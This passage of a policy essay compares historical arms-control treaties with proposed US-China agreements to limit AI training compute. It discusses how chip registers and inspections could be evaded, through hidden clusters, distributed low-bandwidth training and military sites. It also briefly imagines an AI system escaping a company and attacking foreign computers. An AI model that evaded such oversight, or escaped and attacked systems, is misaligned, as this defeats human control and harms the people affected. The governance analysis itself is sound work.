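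Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required much larger changes, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength on both sides, or leaders who worried about the arms race decades ahead. They warn that this is a single case, and historians know far less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Because so many causes worked against the plan, nobody can tell which would have been enough alone to make it fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that people who write about AI mostly take the episode as a warning, though a few want to revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea.

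The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a weaker version of the authority, was founded in 1957. It inspects nuclear plants but does not own them, an arrangement that Oppenheimer's group had rejected as inadequate.

### Five treaties that came into force

Other agreements on dangerous technologies have required less. The table compares five of them, four on weapons and one on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

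| Treaty | What it limits | Who checks | Who enforces | Known cheating | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Battleships and aircraft carriers of five navies | Each member, by spying and reading the press | Each member, by building more ships | Some oversized ships | 1923–36 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear weapons, except those of five countries | IAEA inspectors | UN Security Council | Iraq, Libya and North Korea, among others | Since 1970 |
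| Biological Weapons Convention | All biological weapons | Nobody | UN Security Council, after a complaint | Soviet Union, on a huge scale | Since 1975 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All chemical weapons | Inspectors from the treaty's own organization | Members, who can refer serious cases to the Security Council | Syria, and probably Russia | Since 1997 |
| Montreal Protocol | About 100 chemicals | Members' own reports, and scientists who sample the air | Members, by restricting trade and paying for compliance | Illegal factories in China | Since 1989 |

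The Washington treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The American secretary of state opened the conference in 1921 by offering to scrap 30 ships. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers had read Japan's instructions to its negotiators and knew it would settle for 60 percent. Japan did so, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at their bases in the western Pacific.

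The treaty stopped an expensive race in battleships, but the navies then competed in cruisers, and a second treaty had to limit those in 1930. There was some modest cheating. Italy's last battleships, begun in 1934, weighed over 40,000 tons instead of the permitted 35,000. Japan gave notice that year that it would withdraw, and the limits ended in December 1936. The treaty saved its members a lot of money but did not prevent the war they had feared, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor five years after the limits ended.

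### Inspectors without enforcement

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped keep the number down, and so did American promises to defend Germany, Japan and South Korea, which gave those countries less reason to build their own bombs. South Africa, which had stayed outside the treaty, dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991.

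Iraq exposed the first weakness in the inspections. During the 1980s it secretly tried to enrich uranium while IAEA inspectors visited the sites it had declared, some of them in the same complex as the secret work. The inspectors had no right to look elsewhere. After the Gulf War the agency drew up a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more access, and about 140 countries have accepted it.

In 1992 inspectors in North Korea took samples which showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Over the next 14 years North Korea blocked inspections, made and broke a deal with the United States, announced that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but China would not let them threaten the North Korean government's survival. Detection gave other countries time to act, but they could not agree on what to do. Some states have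 responded to other suspected nuclear programmes by bombing them.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 72,304 tons of chemical weapons, and inspectors watched the destruction of every ton. The United States finished destroying its stockpile in July 2023. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tons. Investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. After they began to assign blame, Russia used its Security Council veto to block the renewal of their mandate.

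The members of the convention got around this veto in June 2018, when they voted 82 to 24 to let the treaty's own organization identify who had carried out such attacks. The vote had no immediate effect on Syria, but it shows that a treaty body can decide a serious question by majority even if a great power objects. In almost thirty years, no member has used its right to demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site in another member's territory, which is the most intrusive power the convention provides.

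### The Soviet bioweapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent. It thought it had little to lose from a treaty without inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and was supposed to make medicines and vaccines. Jebari and Adler cite an estimate that the programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox. Smallpox had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and a campaign had wiped it out in the wild by 1980.

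An anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons plant and said so publicly, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave no country the right to inspect it. Any formal complaint would have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention.

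A defector from the programme later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. A treaty without inspections therefore did harm, because it helped a cheater hide and gave an honest country no way to prove it was complying.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheaters while exposing secret defence research and drug companies' business secrets. Inspections do more harm than good to anyone who complies if inspectors can easily miss violations but can hardly avoid learning other secrets. Biology is close to the worst case, because a small laboratory can do dangerous work with the same equipment it uses for medicine.

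### What went right with ozone

The Montreal Protocol, which every country has joined, has been the most successful of the five. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by 1998. They later decided to eliminate CFCs, and the world has now phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals on the treaty's list.

Joining the Montreal Protocol made sense even for governments that cared little about ozone. Members restricted trade in CFCs with outsiders, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Poorer members got ten extra years to switch, and richer ones have given them more than $4 billion to help pay for it. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so the switch hurt few powerful interests for long.

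Around 2012 someone started making CFC-11 again. Scientists at air-monitoring stations noticed that its concentration was falling too slowly, published their finding in 2018, and in 2019 traced much of the new gas to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell back. It took six years to catch the violation. The delay did little lasting damage because the ozone layer responds slowly, but a similar delay in discovering a secret weapons programme could be disastrous.

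The treaty also includes a small element of world government. Once a chemical is on the list, a two-thirds majority can speed up its elimination, and the decision binds members who voted against it, though they may leave the treaty. States have not accepted similar majority rule over their armies.

### The trade-off between inspection and security

Arming is expensive, so two rivals would usually both gain by agreeing to arm less. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they seldom do. The usual answer, that each fears the other will cheat, is incomplete. A state can prove that it isn't cheating by allowing inspections, so the answer must also explain why states refuse them.

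Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. A visit to check that a base contains no banned missiles, for example, also reveals how to attack the base. Inspection must therefore be open enough to deter cheating, but not so open that the inspecting side would do better to attack, or to build weapons to exploit the weaknesses it has found.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose a secret attempt to arm costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of success, and that success is worth 50 more than getting caught. The attempt is then worth 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 10 to the state, which loses it if the attempt succeeds, since success reveals the attempt, or if the attempt fails and the other side detects it. If *p* is the chance that the other side detects a failed attempt, the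 expected loss from cheating is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*p*). When *p* is at least one third, this loss is at least 4, and the state gains nothing by cheating.

If the chance of success rises to 15 percent, the attempt is worth 6.5, and *p* has to be at least 59 percent. Suppose the state can safely allow only enough openness for a 50 percent chance of detection. An agreement is then possible if the attempt is 10 percent likely to succeed, but not if it is 15 percent likely. A technology that a country can develop quickly and secretly is therefore harder to control, even if nobody's intentions have changed.

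The model also implies that if inspectors learned nothing except whether a state was cheating, the rivals could always reach an agreement, however much they disliked each other and however tempting the weapon was. With perfect inspection, each would be as safe as without an agreement, and both would save the cost of arming.

This conflicts with *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025), which argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its opponents want to overturn the existing order. Coe and Vaynman would reply that good inspection makes a rival's aims irrelevant, since in their model a state that detects cheating can always respond. That goes too far, because inspectors detected cheating in North Korea and nobody stopped it. Trachtenberg's claim is also too strong, because hostile aims did not prevent every useful agreement during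 the Cold War.

### Which cases fit

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships were huge and took years to build in open yards, so spies could count them without inspections. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so limits on air forces or armies would have required inspectors. France insisted on inspections because it feared Germany. Britain refused because inspectors would have found how few weapons it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, Britain's promise to defend it against Germany would have lost its value.

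This comparison involves the same countries in the same years, so differences in trust or ideology cannot easily explain why they agreed about ships but not about aircraft.

Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. By 1972 both sides had satellites that could count missile silos, and they signed SALT I, which limited launchers without inspectors.

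Medium-range missiles on trucks could hide from satellites, so a ban on them required inspectors on the ground. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Soviet leaders refused, and American officials later realized that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology. The two sides settled for permanent access to very few factories. American negotiators also devised a sensor for the factory gate that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under the resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

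The third case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The organization that had hidden Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted to interview its staff and visit his palaces. Saddam had reason to fear the inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide.

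Coe and Vaynman believe that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. The trade-off plausibly explains why Saddam resisted openness, but American law had supported his removal from power since 1998, so full openness might not have saved him.

The five treaties mostly fit the theory too. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors visit civilian reactors and enrichment plants. These sites are large, few in number and slow to produce anything, and they contain few military secrets. Scientists could monitor compliance with the Montreal Protocol from outside a country's borders. The Biological Weapons Convention fits less well, because on this theory states should not have signed a treaty whose violations they could not detect. The Americans signed anyway because they did not expect anyone to gain much by cheating. The theory better explains why the convention's members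 have never managed to add inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman suggest handing inspections to a neutral body that would report only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to trust the body, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq makes that harder. They also expect warships to be much easier to limit than cyber weapons, which look like civilian software and are not large physical objects.

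### The end of New START

The system of nuclear treaties that began with SALT I is now largely gone. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. It left the INF Treaty in 2019, five years after publicly accusing Russia of testing a banned missile. Both countries have since left the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory, and in 2023 Russia withdrew from the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. Fear of Russia has also led five of its neighbours, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

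New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. The two countries still follow some Cold War agreements meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

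The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The five-year wait over the INF Treaty supports this. But the US withdrawal from the treaty did not make Russia give up the missile that violated it, so acting sooner may not have achieved more.

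American officials want China included in any replacement agreement. The Pentagon projects that China will have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). China replies that its arsenal is still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and it has refused to negotiate cuts.

On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Reuters, cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, reported that they set no timeline. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they announced no arms control talks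 and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same statement about nuclear war in 1985, and Mint credits it with helping lead to the INF Treaty two years later. But American and Soviet negotiators were already meeting in 1985, and Gorbachev badly wanted to cut military spending. Neither condition clearly holds now. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that Xi called at the summit for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. Like Gromyko's proposal in 1946, this is an easy position for a country with fewer weapons than its rivals to take, as long as nobody discusses verification.

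Smaller steps are more likely. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, Russia and China warn one another before missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with both of the others, and China voluntarily gave notice of two missile tests over the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. A more ambitious idea is for all three to observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could probably accept this, but the limit would not restrain it much, because it would be unlikely to reach 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has.

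### What the successes have in common

The agreements that worked best limited things that outsiders could detect, such as battleships, missile silos and gases in the air. Other agreements needed inspectors, whom states accepted only where they would learn little else of value. Agreements also worked better when cheating was slow, because rivals had time to respond. A navy that cheated needed years to finish a battleship, and its rivals could start their own in the meantime.

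Good inspection was not enough when a determined government was willing to bear the punishment or had a powerful protector, as North Korea and Syria show. The Montreal Protocol had less trouble because it paid countries to comply and its trade restrictions cost the countries imposing them very little.

A treaty also lasts longer if the strongest states keep benefiting from it. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three reasons for negotiating (disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival) and argues that governments have usually pursued several at once. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance from challengers. This shared interest helps explain why the two rivals worked together to draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets them keep their nuclear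 weapons while almost all other states go without. Japan gained less from the Washington treaty, under which it had accepted a smaller navy, and it left once its government no longer thought the limits served it.

### How selection weakens the inference

States choose which agreements to sign, and they prefer ones that require little of them. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned that a high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that treaties require what states would have done anyway. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never tried to build a bomb. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before the United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, so not all of the 72,304 tons destroyed can be attributed to the treaty.

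A treaty's compliance rate can greatly overstate how much the treaty changed behaviour. Suppose that 100 countries ban a weapon, 90 of them never wanted the weapon, and 5 of the other 10 cheat. The compliance rate is 95 percent, but the ban has changed the behaviour of at most 5 countries. Those 5 may still be very important, since stopping even one government from building nuclear weapons could prevent a war.

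The record of cheating is also incomplete. The Soviet bioweapons programme is counted as a violation only because its scientists talked, and other countries may have hidden theirs more successfully. A treaty without inspections is therefore likely to look better than it is, because fewer of its violations come to light than under a treaty with good inspectors.

Selection effects can also make treaties look less effective than they are. Governments try hardest to control the weapons they fear most, and these are often the hardest to control. The Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons failed and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals succeeded, but this reflects the difference between the technologies more than the skill of the negotiators.

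Comparisons of the same rivals at nearly the same time suffer less from these problems, and they support the view that verification matters. Britain and France agreed on ships but not aircraft, and the superpowers agreed to ban medium-range missiles after redesigning the inspections. But Gorbachev had also come to power between the two rounds of missile talks, and he was more willing than his predecessors to admit inspectors.

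There is much less evidence about agreements on a technology that might give one country a decisive strategic advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that another nuclear weapon adds little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. The Cold War treaties limited the arsenals of countries that could already survive an attack and strike back. The 1946 negotiations, which failed, would have required the leading power to give up its lead before its rival had caught up.

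## An AI agreement led by the United States and China

Like the Baruch Plan, an AI agreement between rivals would require the leading power to give up its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a draft treaty for such an agreement, with a commentary on each article. MIRI, a nonprofit in California, began as a technical research group and turned towards policy in 2023 (Barnett and Scher, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025).

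Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people knew how to do it safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues think that AI companies are not on course to solve the alignment problem in time, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the agreement. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, so someone less pessimistic about alignment could want a much shorter agreement.

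Both countries would have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If both stopped and no other country did, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

### What the agreement would limit

The agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations a training run can use. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

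| Operations in a training run | Rule | Time needed with 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run on site | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than 2 years |

Companies could also retrain existing models, but with no more than 10²³ operations. These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much computing to train as the ban would allow, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit. Forethought's proposed "Intelsat for AGI" would set its limit a thousand times higher.

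The rules on chips start at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, because a smaller cluster would take years to exceed the training limit. Anyone with a more powerful cluster would have to keep it in a facility registered with the coalition. Members would have 120 days to list these clusters, with each chip's type, location and any serial number, and would update the list every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the coalition certified that it had been destroyed.

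Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a registered site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The agreement would ban some research too, because better methods can make up for having fewer chips. Members would have to stop their citizens from researching much more efficient ways to train general AI, ways to train it on scattered small clusters, or designs for better AI chips. The ban would also cover teaching and publishing such work.

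Members could keep using existing AI services and developing narrow systems, such as medical tools and self-driving cars. Countries outside the agreement normally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, which would give them a reason to join. A country might join, build its own chip industry and then leave, so even sales of chipmaking machines between members would need approval from both the United States and China.

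The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which would run the coalition and decide by consensus. A technical body would handle the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. The body's director could tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan could accept inspections of its chip factories without joining the coalition, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

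### One suspected violation

Suppose a Chinese engineer tells American officials that an unregistered building contains 2,000 H100s. Members would have to protect him from retaliation and offer him asylum. The complaint would then go through four steps:

1. The United States notifies China, the council and the director of the technical body. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain the building.
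2. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States asks the council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site.
3. If the council agrees, China must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both countries approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.
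4. If the inspectors find banned training, the council can order more monitoring, make China give up the chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

The third and fourth steps have a serious flaw. The council acts only by consensus and China makes up half of it, so China could block an inspection of its own building and any punishment afterwards. The United States could do the same. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, handles this better because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it.

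The United States would still learn something from a refusal, and the draft lets a member with credible evidence take protective actions without the council's permission, as a last resort. Henry Wallace's argument about the Baruch Plan, that a veto cannot stop a country from acting alone, applies here too. But the United States would have few options between a complaint and an attack except sanctions, and China might have refused only to protect an unrelated military secret.

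The procedure takes about six days if China uses all the time it has. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 2,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in that time, so a banned training run could finish before the inspectors arrived. The limit is deliberately below the level that Scher and colleagues expect to be dangerous, so this would not necessarily be a disaster. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take the same chips 16 years.

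### How much a hidden cluster could do

A larger secret data centre can do more but is easier to find. The table below combines Scher and colleagues' rough judgments about detection with training times calculated from their assumptions.

| H100 chips in the cluster | How hard it is to find | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Possibly very hard | 4 months | 32 years |
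| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A secret project could therefore break the limit with a cluster that might escape notice, but it would struggle to train anything a hundred times larger. That is reassuring only if a given ability keeps requiring the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount has fallen by two-thirds each year. If this continued for five years, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²¹. Sixteen H100s could train it in three days without requiring anyone's approval.

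Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

This is a good reason to restrict research, but the research ban is also the hardest part of the agreement to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The coalition could interview such people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations, which might be enough to expose a large programme. Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, in which case the coalition would face something like Bostrom's "easy nukes".

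Existing AI systems could also do the research themselves. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought the models of August 2025 were not clearly able to speed up work on superintelligence much. By September 2026 Amodei thought this had changed. If he is right, stopping new training would no longer be enough. Inspectors would have to know what people were using permitted models for, which Scher and colleagues warned might eventually become impossible.

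### Which checks work now

Much of the equipment for watching registered chips already exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear material. Similar devices and on-site inspectors could together show that chips had not moved and were switched off. The draft agreement would require owners to switch off any AI hardware that inspectors could not otherwise verify. The coalition could therefore start before better verification methods were ready, though the shutdowns would be a serious loss to anyone who relied on the chips.

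If the chips stay on, inspectors have to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Chips that train a large model together normally exchange far more data than chips that run it, so slow connections between them can prevent training while still letting them run models. Inspectors could also measure power use and heat, or repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. Scher and colleagues say research on these methods is at an early stage.

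Slow connections may be a weaker barrier than they look. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind showed that separate groups of chips could train a small language model together while exchanging about 500 times less data than usual. Nobody can make that result secret again, although a ban could slow further work. The research also weakens the 16-chip threshold, because a government could try to spread one training run over many clusters, each below that size.

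Eventually, chips might contain hardware that reports how they are used or disables them if their owner breaks the rules. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand secret tampering by a capable government. By late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, who also studied verification in 2025, were somewhat more hopeful because they thought governments could combine six largely independent kinds of checks, from secure chips to whistleblowers, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. But they added that many of the necessary tools had not yet been built or properly tested.

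Military data centres involve a trade-off between inspection and security. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Governments would probably insist on these exceptions, but the exceptions would give them a reason to put a forbidden project inside a military base.

It therefore seems possible to verify an agreement about large data centres if inspectors can stay on site, but verifying an agreement about research would depend much more on spies and informers.

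### One laboratory for the world

Rival states could instead agree to let advanced AI research continue in one place. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on this research. Its member states would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same limit that MIRI later chose. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) contains draft treaty language for such a ban.

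MAGIC would first try to build models about as capable as GPT-4, one of the best at the time, using designs that people could understand and prove safe. It would build more capable models only after that, and slowly. All members would share the benefits, which would probably begin with scientific and medical discoveries.

| Problem | MIRI's draft | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Chip register, inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | Cloud companies block large runs, and members check one another |
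| More efficient algorithms | Research ban, and lower limits if necessary | Lower limits over time, and secrecy about risky discoveries |
| Smaller chip clusters | Registration above 16 H100s, and a ban on research into scattered training | A directory of AI chips, and controls on their export |
| Concentrated power | Nobody builds superintelligence, but two governments control the limits | One laboratory builds the most advanced AI, and members share the benefits |

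MAGIC is similar to the Atomic Development Authority that Oppenheimer's group proposed in 1946, and its monopoly would make cheating just as easy to recognize. Cheating would be nearly as easy to recognize under MIRI's draft, which doesn't create a monopoly but treats every unauthorized run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence.

The plan is weaker against secret government projects. Cloud companies can see when a customer starts a very large training run, but a government that wanted to cheat would use its own data centre. Hausenloy and colleagues make members responsible for checking one another and leave the detailed enforcement rules to others.

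The laboratory would also produce discoveries worth stealing. Hausenloy and colleagues propose keeping its computers off the internet, dividing researchers into separate groups, and imprisoning people who reveal secrets. They point out that the wartime atomic bomb project employed 130,000 people and stayed secret for years. Although the public didn't know about the project, Soviet spies inside it passed the bomb's design to Moscow.

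MAGIC has a more serious problem if it succeeds, because whoever directed the laboratory might gain a decisive strategic advantage. The project could then become a world government in the way Forethought describes. Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the ban but accept that far fewer may take part in the most advanced research. Members left out of that research would have to trust the others with the most powerful technology in the world.

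MIRI's draft avoids this danger for as long as the ban lasts, but it concentrates power. The United States and China could change the treaty without other members' votes, and every member government would gain new authority over data centres and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that, without an agreement, superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control. This is a strong answer if superintelligence is close, but if it is many decades away, people would live under the new controls for a long time before getting much protection from them.

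Scher and colleagues also list an internationally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban. Their plan might therefore end with something like MAGIC, and members would then have to decide who controlled it, though they would have had more time to think about it.

MAGIC would have a political advantage because it offers members new discoveries as well as protection. But its monopoly could slow safety research by leaving fewer independent groups to try different ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, though more sites would be harder to secure.

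### What the two governments have agreed

Scher and colleagues wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. The two governments have talked much more since then, but about smaller steps.

In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start government talks on AI. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". In September China's commerce ministry announced that the first talks had taken place as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

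Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, because Trump prefers that term for AI in general. China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

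The incident channel could help prevent a war that neither side wanted. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, American officials could quickly explain that they had not ordered the attack. Negotiators in an earlier round of talks had considered notifications about incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would count or what each side would reveal. Either government could therefore decide not to report an embarrassing accident.

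On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent gave the most specific account the next day. He said that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

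The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi asked the United States to work with China to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

The military understanding goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but neither country can easily check whether the other keeps it. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update could remove the approval step. The word "involved" is also vague enough to cover an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by a computer. The understanding might still influence how both armed forces train and buy equipment, but like the Biological Weapons Convention, it relies on promises without inspections.

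At the same gathering in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). These positions are compatible if Trump will accept an arrangement with China but not one that gives other countries a say. The officials' first accounts of Shenzhen described what the leaders had agreed but gave no results from the planned exchange on testing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

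### The United Nations

The United Nations has created two bodies that include the countries left out of these talks. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who will write a yearly report on AI's risks and opportunities. It also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, and neither can make binding rules.

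The panel could still help the two rivals reach an agreement. American and Chinese negotiators are more likely to agree on a limit if they accept the same account of the danger, and each side might distrust an account written by the other's scientists. The UN could not enforce a limit on either country, since each could veto enforcement. The American government has also rejected international control over AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has supported an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Infostart reports that he has also urged Washington and Beijing to talk directly.

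### How much further the talks could go

The best argument for expecting more is that rivals can reach narrow agreements without trusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, and less than seven weeks later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, so that each country could check for itself whether the other was complying.

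The United States and China could do something similar by registering only their largest data centres. Scher and colleagues mention a staged version of their plan, in which members would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days and sites with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. The two governments could adopt the first stage without the rest of the treaty. Neither would have to stop training models, and each could use satellites to check the other's list.

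A register would allow inspectors to begin work sooner if the governments later agreed on a limit, though it would not make AI safe. It might also make each country more willing to cut corners on safety if it revealed that the two were nearly level, as Emery-Xu and colleagues found in their model of highly decisive races.

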